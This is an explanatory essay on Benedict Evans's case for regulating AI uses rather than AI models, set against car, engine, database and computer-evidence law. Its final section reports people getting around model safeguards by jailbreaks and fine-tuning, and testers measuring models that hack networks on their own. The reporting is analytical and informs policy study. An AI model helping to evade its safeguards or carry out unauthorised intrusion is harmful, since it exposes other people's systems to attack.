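# Benedict Evans's case for regulating AI applications rather than AI itself

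## What does Benedict Evans argue about regulating AI?

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, argues that governments should regulate AI through many separate rules, each fitted to a particular problem, rather than through a law about AI itself. He puts AI in the same class as the car, the database and the spreadsheet, which are general-purpose technologies that many industries use for unrelated purposes. He says governments regulate those technologies in this way. He makes the case most fully in a short essay from March 2024, though parts of the argument date back to 2019.

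Evans started out as an equity analyst during the dot-com bubble. The Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans* page lists later strategy jobs at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal. In a February 2022 interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on tech and the unpredictability of prediction with Benedict Evans*, he said he was at Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, from the beginning of 2014 to the end of 2019. He has worked for himself since then. He says his weekly newsletter has 175,000 subscribers in *What matters in tech?*, the biography on his website.

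### Models and applications

Evans's argument depends on the distinction between a model and an application. A model is the trained AI system before anyone builds it into a product or uses it for a task. An application is a particular use of a model, such as scoring loan requests or answering patients' questions. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, often a different company, uses it in a product or an organisation. One model can have thousands of applications.

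A legislator can therefore choose use-based regulation, which covers what people do with a technology and mainly binds the deployer or user, or model-level regulation, which covers the model whatever its use and mainly binds the developer.

Evans's description of older software illustrates the difference between a technology and its applications. In *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (Thompson, 2026), he said that a typical big American company runs about 400 separate business applications, each of them "a thin SQL wrapper". SQL is the standard language for getting data in and out of databases, so he meant that each product is a database with something useful on top. One of his examples was Everlaw, a company that sells software for sifting documents in lawsuits. Everlaw is technically a database with systems for managing users and files, but lawyers buy it because it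 solves a problem they have. Evans was discussing business strategy, but the point extends to regulation. A law about databases would cover Everlaw, a dating app and a payroll system, but would contain few useful rules for any of them.

### From databases and cars to AI

In *Face recognition and AI ethics* (September 2019), Evans compared worries about face recognition with those about relational databases when they arrived in the 1970s and early 1980s. People worried first that databases would hold bad data or build a society's existing prejudices into machinery, and second that somebody would use good data to do bad things. Evans found both worries in the debate over face recognition and took them seriously. His examples ranged from a cancer detector that had actually learned to spot the rulers in dermatologists' photographs to the Chinese state's surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

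Evans questioned where the law should step in. When Bernie Madoff's investment fraud collapsed, he wrote, nobody demanded tighter regulation of Excel, because the right place to intervene was financial services. Even "financial services" was too broad, since governments handle mortgages, credit cards, the stock market and bank capital separately. A single face-recognition law would have to cover unlocking a phone, turning yourself into a cartoon kitten, spotting loyalty-card holders in a supermarket and deciding where the police may use cameras. He thought such a law "unlikely to be very effective". He described the problem as finding "the right level of abstraction", a phrase from programming, where engineers build systems in layers and try to fix a fault in the layer that caused it.

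In *Regulating technology* (July 2020), Evans addressed the growing political pressure on the big internet companies, using cars as his main comparison. He argued that words like "cars", "banking" and "tech" each cover many largely unrelated problems, which different people are in a position to address. Governments can tell Ford to reduce emissions, but not to fix parking or build bicycle lanes, because those are other people's jobs. Criminals' use of cars is a matter for the police, not mechanical engineers. Similarly, he argued that breaking up General Motors would not have cured traffic congestion, and that changing Instagram's owner would not stop teenage girls from seeing self-harm content.

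The 2020 essay also discusses trade-offs, which matter later in his case. The head of one European competition agency described ordering a technology company to do something that the privacy regulator then forbade. If such conflicts already arise within one industry, a general law does not remove them, because someone still has to choose between the competing demands.

In 2022 Evans told the McKinsey Global Institute that car policy is "like, 30 different questions" and that technology policy is more like 50. The following year, in Mosaic Ventures' *When tech says "no"*, he suggested testing individual proposals by sorting the industry's objections into three kinds. In the first, companies dislike a rule but can live with it. In the second, the rule will do serious damage that its drafters have not noticed. His example was a Californian law on gig workers that, by his account, came close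 to banning freelance work. In the third, the rule demands something impossible, such as encryption that only the right governments can break. Legislators who treat every objection as the first kind will eventually pass rules that do serious damage or cannot be followed.

Evans took up AI laws at the end of 2023 in his slide deck *AI, and everything else* (Evans, 2023). One slide reads "And a rush to regulate?", and another lists AI with privacy, competition and encryption as regulatory questions. He made the argument most bluntly just after New Year in *Benedict Evans*, an interview with the marketing magazine Contagious, where he said that passing a law on AI is like passing a law on spreadsheets.

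### The March 2024 essay

Evans combined these points in his March 2024 essay *The problem of AI ethics*, which opens with the British Post Office. In the late 1990s the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed postmasters who run most of those branches almost immediately began reporting cash shortfalls they could not explain, and the Post Office prosecuted them for theft. Horizon had bugs that could produce false shortfalls. Some people at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew this, yet staff testified in court that the system worked.

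Evans described close to a thousand convictions over 15 years, many more people whom the Post Office falsely accused and forced to settle, and at least four suicides. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, which published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, also counted about 1,000 convictions. The Independent dates them from 1999 to 2015. Evans's figure for suicides now looks too low, because Williams found "a real possibility" of a causal connection between Horizon and 13 suicides. The inquiry also heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide, ten of whom had attempted it, and put the number of people eligible for compensation at around 10,000. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the human impact "disastrous". Evans was writing sixteen months earlier and had said "at least" four, so the higher figure does not weaken his argument.

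Horizon contained no machine learning, and Evans calls it 1970s technology. It still fits the usual description of a dangerous AI system, since a computer that was hard to diagnose "decided" that money was missing and officials went along with it. Yet nobody responded to the Horizon scandal by calling for "Database Ethics" or a "SQL Regulator". Evans blamed Fujitsu, the Post Office and courts that did not test the evidence. He wrote that the scandal was the refusal to admit the bugs, rather than the bugs themselves.

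The inquiry largely supports that diagnosis. Senior people at the Post Office knew that the earlier version of Horizon could make errors, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while it prosecuted people, as Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams attributed the suffering to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon".

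I would not say that the case proves quite as much as Evans wants from it, however.

A rule requiring software suppliers to disclose known faults, whatever business the customer is in, would have applied directly to Horizon. The scandal therefore shows that a regulator for databases would have missed the cause, but not that every general rule about software would have.

The essay's next example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX had eight different balance sheets in one spreadsheet, and no one asked Microsoft to stop that from happening again. A spreadsheet regulator, Evans wrote, "would be the wrong level of abstraction". Like his Madoff example from 2019, the FTX example works because fraud is already illegal and the people who can detect it know about finance.

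Evans then turned to AI, which he said people will use for parole decisions, mortgages, marking school tests, catching shoplifters, shaping wind turbine blades and laying out cycle lanes. Some of these uses raise questions of bias, some could kill people, and some do neither. He used a then-current row over Google's Gemini model as a case study. It is hard to decide what a search engine should tell someone who asks about ways to commit suicide, and that question continues a decade of argument about content moderation. It has nothing to do with how researchers should test generative AI that they use to find drugs for multiple sclerosis. Evans found it very hard to imagine one field of ethics that covers both.

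Then come the cars again, with a longer list. No single government department and no single law covers all of the following:

- how General Motors treats its dealers
- collision and safety standards
- congestion charges in big cities
- whether the tax code encourages low-density housing
- teenage boys who drink and drive too fast
- the security of national oil supplies

The last step in Evans's argument is about timing. Cars went 75 years without compulsory seat belts, and nobody intends to wait that long to regulate technology. But most people grew up with cars and understand them, whereas even people in the industry could not say what generative AI would look like by the end of the year. Evans compared the lawmakers of 2024 to people writing laws about aeroplanes and cars in 1910. He thought they should be humble and expect that much of what they wrote might be irrelevant within a year.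 The seat-belt example fits this argument a little awkwardly, since a reader could equally take it as a warning about what happens when governments wait.

### Two arguments in one

Evans writes essays and not syllogisms, but the reasoning comes apart fairly cleanly into premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, which people will put to many unrelated uses.
2. The harms arise in those uses, and they differ in what goes wrong, who can prevent it and what expertise prevention takes.
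3. A rule works when it addresses a definite problem and binds someone who can do something about it.
4. A law about "AI" as such groups problems by the technology they share, which reveals little about how to solve any of them.
5. AI is also changing so fast that nobody knows what it will look like in a year or two.
6. Laws that people write about a technology at that stage are likely to miss what later matters.
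7. Therefore lawmakers should regulate particular problems, whether or not AI is involved, and should be modest about early laws on AI itself.

Evans argues in premises 1 to 4 that AI is too varied for one law, and in premises 5 and 6 that it changes too quickly to be regulated early. In the summary attached to the essay, he asks whether to write laws about a technology with entirely different uses in different industries, and then, "How about if it's changing entirely every 18 months?"

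A technology can be hard to regulate because it has many uses or because it changes quickly, and either can be true without the other. Spreadsheets have barely changed in decades, but a general law on spreadsheets would still be a strange idea because people use them for so many things. A new kind of heart valve, by contrast, might have only one use but a design that changes every few months. One regulator with the right expertise could oversee it, but any detailed rule written this year might be useless by next year.

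The two arguments also lead to different advice. The argument from variety is permanent and gives no reason to delay, so a government that accepts it could pass a rule on AI in mortgage lending tomorrow. The argument from speed is a reason to wait or to write rules loosely, and it stops applying once the technology stops changing so quickly. It also counts against narrow rules as much as broad ones, because a detailed mortgage rule can go out of date too. Someone who holds both views has to explain why the narrow rules that the first recommends would not become outdated. Evans does not spell out an answer, but he would presumably say that a rule against unfair lending need not mention the technology, so it would still apply as the technology changes.

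The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If a model could do harm whatever anyone had chosen to use it for, the comparison with spreadsheets would fail. Evans was not certain that the comparison would last. In the Contagious interview he described two possible futures, one with a handful of giant, expensive and very general models that everything else plugs into, and one in which models are as numerous and unremarkable as databases. He said it was not clear that AI would look quite like databases. He also predicted that AI would in time be just software, "Unless, of course, it goes to AGI and kills us all". He was joking, but his argument would not cover a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the general abilities of a person.

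### What he is willing to regulate

Evans accepts some regulation of technology. In 2019 he accepted that governments could ban or control particular uses of face recognition, require audits to catch mistakes, and give people the right to see or delete their data. He thought companies' own ethics boards were necessary but insufficient, partly because a firm that refuses to build something cannot stop others from building it. The following year he wrote that technology was going to become a regulated industry, like banking, airlines and oil refining. All companies obey employment and criminal law, he argued, but some industries also have problems specific enough to need their own laws. In his Mosaic Ventures essay, he wrote that companies could live with the European rule requiring online marketplaces to offer an appeal to people they ban, though he described it as a nuisance.

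Evans argued in 2020, citing figures for American retail banks, that compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms, so regulation tends to slow innovation and hold back start-ups. In a companion essay of March 2024, *Who cares about tech regulation?*, he wrote that most technology laws do not affect most technology companies, just as safety standards for cars meant little to an engineer working on gas turbines. He named AI in the same essay as one of the structural changes that do "change everything", but he does not think its importance is a reason to regulate all of it under one statute.

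He has kept to this position since. In April 2024 he discussed AI and the differences between American and European regulation with the analyst Ben Thompson. In September 2025 he said on the podcast *The Knowledge Project* (transcribed in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*) that AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone", and that in ten years it will just be software. That forecast supports his argument about regulation, because if AI is another stage in the history of computing, the way governments treated earlier software is a sensible guide.

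The list of key ideas on Farnam Street's page for the podcast episode also paraphrases Evans's view of regulation that treats AI like a weapon: a country that makes it hard to build models and start companies cannot complain when innovation happens elsewhere. Someone who believes that some models are as dangerous as weapons could agree and still think that losing some innovation is worthwhile, just as most countries accept the drawbacks of restricting actual weapons.

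"Regulate driving, not engines" is a paraphrase of Evans's argument, not a quotation. He came closest to saying it in a remark to the McKinsey Global Institute about laws on "how we drive" that have nothing to do with car companies. The engine comparison comes from Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, whom Willison quotes as objecting in 2023 that "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage."

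Evans is less absolute than the slogan suggests. His own list of car rules includes collision standards, and he says without complaint that governments tell General Motors to fit seat belts and airbags. Those rules bind the manufacturer wherever the buyer later drives. By the same logic, a rule could bind the developer of a model if it addressed a specific problem that the developer was the right party to fix. His argument does exclude a single law for everything called AI.

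## Were cars, engines and databases regulated only through their uses?

Cars, engines and databases were not regulated only through their uses. Evans is right that no single law covers cars, but many of the separate laws bind manufacturers rather than drivers, and American agencies certify some engines before they go into a vehicle. Databases fit his account better, though Sweden once required permits for computerised registers of people, and Europe now has a data-protection law that covers every industry.

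### Where the rules on cars apply

The car policies on Evans's list bind different people:

| What the rule covers | Examples | Who mainly has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Licences, speed limits, drink-driving laws, wearing a seat belt | Whoever is driving |
| The car | Crash standards, fitting seat belts and airbags | The manufacturer |
| The engine | Emissions limits | The maker of the engine or car |
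| The surroundings | Road design, the content of fuel, fuel taxes, congestion charges | Road authorities, refiners, motorists |

Seat belt rules covered both how cars were built and how people used them. A federal standard required American manufacturers to fit belts from 1968. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them, a rule that would have been useless if cars didn't have belts.

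For decades, American road safety policy dealt mainly with drivers, which suited carmakers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused them of blaming motorists for injuries that better-designed cars would have prevented. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, a year in which more than 50,000 people died on American roads. William Haddon, the doctor who first ran the new safety agency, later drew up a grid for deciding where to intervene, now called the Haddon matrix. It crosses the person, the vehicle and the surroundings with the periods before, during and after a crash. A campaign against drunk driving belongs in one cell, an airbag in another and a quick ambulance service in a third.

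The best place for a rule can also change. In 2020 Evans wrote that governments set speed limits "but we don't build them into cars". The European Union had required speed limiters on heavy lorries since the 1990s, and since July 2024 every new car sold there has needed a system that detects the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car, though the driver can override it. Only drivers and the police used to be able to do much about speeding, but cheap cameras and digital maps now let manufacturers help prevent it too.

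Britain passed a Motor Car Act in 1903, before the 1910 date in Evans's comparison. It made owners register their cars and drivers hold licences, and British law still requires both. It also set a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, which drivers widely ignored and Parliament abolished in 1930. One statute is weak evidence, but in this case the rules about who was responsible lasted much longer than the speed limit.

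Campaigners for AI laws also use cars as an example. Birtwistle's *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation* starts from the idea that nobody would design new cars without road safety laws. That is true today, but manufacturers designed cars without them for most of the car's first 70 years, so neither side can use the comparison to settle when AI should be regulated.

### Engines and electric motors

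The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies an ordinary car as a whole vehicle, which technicians test on rollers. For heavy trucks, the agency certifies the engine instead, because a company such as Cummins sells the same diesel engine to several truck and bus builders. The maker runs the engine on a test bench through a set cycle of speeds and loads and measures the grams of each pollutant emitted per unit of work. If the results are within the limits, the EPA issues a certificate for that "engine family", a group of engines with similar designs. The maker cannot legally sell the engine in the United States without this certificate.

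These certificates depend partly on how the engine will be used. The EPA has separate rules for engines in road vehicles, farm and construction machinery, locomotives and ships, and it sorts road engines by the weight of truck they are meant for. Within a category, though, the maker has to meet the standard whether the engine goes into a delivery truck or a school bus.

Aviation regulators separate a general-purpose component from its uses even more clearly. The Federal Aviation Administration issues type certificates, which approve a design, for engines as well as for complete aircraft. An engine maker has to run a 150-hour endurance test and show, among other things, that the engine can cope with sucking in birds and that its casing will contain a broken blade. The same engine can then be used in several aircraft. General Electric's CF6-80C2, for example, has powered Boeing 747s and 767s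 and Airbus A300s. The aircraft manufacturer still needs a separate certificate for each aircraft design with the engine installed.

Arthur Mensch's objection that nobody can regulate an engine "devoid of usage" is therefore wrong about actual engines. Evans avoids this mistake, since he accepts that governments can tell Ford to cut emissions. Engineers can measure dirty exhaust and weak fan blades on a test bench, and the engine's maker is best placed to fix these faults, but no bench test can show whether a lorry driver will drive drunk.

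Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, makes much the same case as Evans, using the electric motor as his example. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he calls the motor a technology and the blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs that use it applications. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would close down or make motors too small for most purposes. That might prevent some bombs, but the public would lose the blenders and dialysis machines. Ng was opposing SB 1047, a California AI bill that he thought would put AI developers in a similar position. He would regulate risky applications instead, and accepts banning whole classes of them, such as certain munitions.

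Ng credits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle behind this, that safety is a property of applications rather than of technologies or models. The Computing and Society blog post *How should AI be regulated?* notes that Ng has stakes in several AI start-ups, while Narayanan leans towards cautious scepticism about AI. People who disagree about how much AI can do may still agree that models are the wrong thing to regulate.

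Governments do regulate electric motors themselves. Since 1997 American law has set minimum efficiency levels for many general-purpose motors, and the European Union has similar rules. An inefficient motor wastes electricity whether it drives a pump or a conveyor belt, and its manufacturer can make it more efficient. Ng's point about liability still holds, because the manufacturer cannot control whether a customer builds a bomb. But his example supports a narrower principle than the one he draws, namely that makers should answer for what they can control, including some properties of the motor itself.

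### Databases and the Swedish permits

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for building neural networks, compares AI with databases and transistors. In a November 2023 statement that Willison quotes, he accepted that reckless uses of AI might need regulation, as might monopolistic behaviour by companies that provide language models, but he thought the technology itself did not. He wrote of limits on a model's size or computing power, "It's pointless and it won't age well," and compared them to limits on the size of databases.

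Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, imagined such limits in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, a response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In his version of the 1970s, frightened officials let only IBM make large databases. Everyone else has to keep theirs small or follow rules that IBM helps to write and no start-up can afford. He also imagined regulators capping spreadsheets at 255 rows because they think people cannot understand anything bigger. The number came from the 8-bit integers in early software and would have been obsolete within five years.

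Sinofsky criticized the order's compute threshold, which applied a rule to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The export controls of the 1990s are a good precedent for his and Chollet's worry about fixed numbers. The United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, and officials had to keep raising the limit as ordinary machines reached it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the controls.

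Sinofsky was writing about the United States, where he remembers a government that cared about innovation and regulated only known problems. Sweden had something like the database law he imagined. Its Data Act of 1973, usually described as the first national data-protection law, required a permit to keep a computerised register of people. A new agency, the Data Inspection Board, issued the permits and could set conditions on what a register contained and how its owner used it. The Act covered shops with customer files as well as banks and government departments.

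This suited a country with a few expensive mainframes. As computers became cheaper, the Board had to deal with a growing number of harmless registers, and in 1982 parliament limited the permit requirement to the more sensitive ones. Desktop computers and the internet then spread personal information through documents, emails and web pages that were nothing like the registers of 1973. Sweden replaced the Act in 1998 with a law based on a European directive.

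That directive still generally required organisations to notify a regulator about their processing of personal data. The European Union abandoned this system in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. According to its preamble, notification created costs and paperwork without always improving protection, so regulators should concentrate on high-risk processing. Organisations now have general duties instead. They must have a legal basis for using personal data, keep it secure and let people see the data held about them. Before high-risk processing, they must also assess the dangers and consult the regulator if they cannot reduce them enough.

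The change partly supports Evans's view. The Swedish parliament tied the permits to a particular technology, and they became unworkable as that technology spread. Modern law deals with personal data, whether an organisation keeps it in a database or in an orderly paper filing system. But modern law is also very broad. A law on databases would be of little use for the lawsuit software, dating app and payroll system, yet all three must follow the GDPR, and its rules on security and access make sense for each of them.

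The GDPR mainly binds the organisation that decides how to use the data, not the company that sold it the database. A rule can therefore apply across all industries without regulating the technology's maker. Evans tends to treat a broad rule as a rule on the technology itself, which makes broad rules look less reasonable than they are.

The United States took a route closer to the one he recommends. Congress passed separate laws for credit files in 1970, federal agencies' records in 1974 and, later, medical information. Separate laws also have drawbacks. Pixel Envy's *Managing ‘A.I.’ Risks* observes that Sinofsky himself has criticised the patchwork of privacy laws that American states have proposed.

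### Computers as witnesses

Evans partly blamed the Horizon scandal on "a court system failing to test the evidence properly". He did not mention that English law required courts to assume the computer was working.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents from evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry errors. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999.

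Courts in England and Wales have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. A postmaster could see a shortfall on the screen, but Fujitsu held the technical records that might have explained it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the presumption was questionable from the start and blames it on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission.

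This was a general rule about software, and it probably harmed the postmasters more than any gap in the rules on post offices did. It also applied well beyond their cases. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* mentions payment disputes as another area where it matters.

Section 69 might not have saved the postmasters, though. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for them without being a computer expert. Staff did vouch for Horizon, so the prosecution might well have met the old test. The Post Office also failed in its duty as a prosecutor to disclose the known bugs. That duty is general too, but it applies to all prosecutions rather than to software in particular.

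Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025 and promised to summarise the responses, but its consultation page still had no summary in September 2026. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He accepted in the same debate that this might be right, but said that it "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

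The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was cautious. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish, in every case with computer output, that the computer was working. The committee approved a narrower draft, meant to make lawyers comply with existing conditions for hearsay evidence from computers, and left ministers to consult the peers about it. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and did not change Part 20, which covers hearsay, and the presumption survived both attempts at reform.

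Evans would recognise the ministry's difficulty. If Parliament simply restored section 69, the section could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts. The ministry would rather limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's alert, and exclude what a device merely records. It would exclude breathalyser readouts, which shows how hard the line is to draw.

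Other countries have managed with stricter rules. Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, responded to the argument that computers are too common for the law to change. If computing is so pervasive, she asked in a speech published on Parallel Parliament, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?" Thimbleby (2025) goes further in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, arguing that both digital technology and its developers need regulating.

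### When is it too early?

Sinofsky also argued in his 2023 essay that it was too early to regulate AI, because it had "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". The blog Pixel Envy replied that OpenAI and others were already selling biased models. It also saw an awkward pattern in his argument and a similar one by Ben Thompson, in which rules are premature while an industry is young, and a few years later its companies are large enough to influence whatever lawmakers write. Pixel Envy thought waiting too long was worse than regulating too early.

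David Collingridge, a British academic, described this dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they can see the effects, changing it has become expensive.

Sinofsky returned to the subject in July 2026, in a podcast that Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, titled "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". According to the summary of Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky*, he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks. AI products were on the market by then, so a lack of products was no longer a reason to wait. Lack of understanding is a weaker reason, because it has no obvious end. Anyone who says "not yet" should be able to say what would change their mind. Sinofsky's test from 2023, problems in products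 that people can buy, is reasonable, and AI had met it long before the podcast.

His point about existing law is stronger. In 2023 he wrote that a doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot escape liability by blaming the computer, and no AI law is necessary for that. Governments also have options short of passing a law. Computing and Society suggests that they bring companies together to agree on technical standards, as railway companies had to agree on the width of their tracks. One company is unlikely to watermark its AI's text if its rivals do not, but a shared standard could get all of them to do it.

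The historical comparison supports Evans's 2020 position, that each rule should apply where somebody can act on the problem, but it does not support regulating uses alone. For a truck's exhaust, that means regulating the engine. A rule on AI models would similarly need to address a danger that someone can find in the model before anyone chooses an application, and that the developer can reduce better than later users can.

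## Do general-purpose frontier models break the pattern?

Frontier models fit Evans's pattern for most of what people do with AI, but not for a few severe dangers. Computer hacking is now the best documented of these. Testers can measure a model's ability to break into computer systems without knowing what any customer will use it for. It is less clear whether a rule on the developer would do much to limit that ability.

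### The 2023 case for regulating frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the original case for treating these models separately. They were concerned with highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They didn't think any model on the market had reached that point. They wrote that rules for particular sectors were valuable but would probably leave some of the most severe risks uncovered.

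They gave three reasons. The first, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem, is that developers cannot predict everything a model will be able to do, testers cannot try every task, and users keep discovering new abilities after release. For instance, people got much better answers from existing models just by telling them to reason step by step. The second, the deployment safety problem, is that developers cannot reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. The third, the proliferation problem, is that a frontier model costs a great deal to train but little to run or copy. Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

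The paper therefore called for safety standards, risk assessments before release and more information for regulators, with licences as a possibility for the riskiest work. It also conceded, in support of Evans's case, that the harm in what a model does can come almost wholly from circumstances that its developer cannot see while building it. A model that writes good company newsletters can also write good propaganda.

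### What testers have found since

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to a few major technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model could be used to attack other people's software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model. Anthropic did not build it specifically for hacking, but it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

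A month later, some security specialists thought the alarm was exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests had rated an OpenAI model as powerful as Mythos.

The research group Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some comparisons that rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as equal to Mythos Preview used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

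The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked open-source project, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The evidence from December is stronger. In the spring, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every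 time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test's limits: AISI had switched the safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September a security testing firm had also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. These limits matter a lot for estimating the danger to a well-defended bank, but less for the argument about regulation, because the ability to hack plainly comes with the model.

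### Dangerous abilities before any use

Evans's argument depends on harms arising in particular uses, and these results challenge that argument. AISI didn't need to know whether OpenAI's customers would be hospitals or games studios. OpenAI also classifies its models by ability. When it announced a potential shift in hacking capability in August 2026, it measured the shift against a "Critical" threshold whose definition doesn't specify an application. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention.

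The 2023 worry about unexpected capabilities has held up well, as the speed of the change has also surprised the people who measure it. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new estimate too.

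However, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), a researcher whose work helped establish how developers now train language models, argues that whatever a model is able to do, it causes no harm until somebody runs it in a system that can affect the world. Until then, its weights are a list of numbers that do nothing. He distinguishes release, which means giving the weights and code to someone else, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them, and he would regulate only deployment. In his view, a model by itself is no more safe or unsafe than pen and paper.

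But regulators test an engine before anyone can sell it, even though an engine on a shelf does nothing either. Howard's definition of deployment is also very wide, covering both ChatGPT and the API through which other companies pay to use OpenAI's models, and even a developer's internal use. A law on deployment in that sense would bind OpenAI before any customer had chosen an application. Howard is therefore closer to Anderljung and colleagues than he sounds, and they mainly disagree about whether the law should restrict the release of open-weight models.

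### Faults that a deployer cannot repair

A company that licenses a model may see it make mistakes without being able to find out why. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, agree with Evans that which risks matter depends on the use. A tendency to invent facts may be harmless in a brainstorming session and serious in the summary of a legal contract. Yet the model has this tendency however the customer uses it. Developers usually keep their training data secret, and buyers often do not learn how the developer tested the model.

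There are also some repairs that only the developer can make. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. A bank or hospital using the model over the internet could not have retrained it that way.

The counterargument is that a developer often cannot foresee the fault. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. The deployer may also have caused the fault, since a model can behave very differently after a deployer writes its instructions or fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data).

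Howard illustrates how much fine-tuning can change with Qwen 2, an open-weight Chinese model from Alibaba that repeated the Communist Party's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version described the detention of Uyghurs in detail. Deployers who have the weights can evidently repair quite a lot, but others can use the same technique to remove safeguards.

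Evans could also argue that holding companies liable for how they use AI will put pressure on their suppliers without further regulation. A bank that is liable for unfair lending will ask its supplier for test results or buy from somebody else. That works for a large bank, but less well for a small clinic dealing with one of a handful of powerful developers. Requiring developers to tell customers what they tested and what they found would help, and a regulator could enforce that requirement without having to decide whether a model is "safe".

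### People who ignore rules on use

Rules on use work best against organisations that can lose a licence, and less well against criminals, who have already decided to break the law. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two commercial models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged ten requests. Better safeguards would help only to a limited extent, because a request to probe a network can look the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed.

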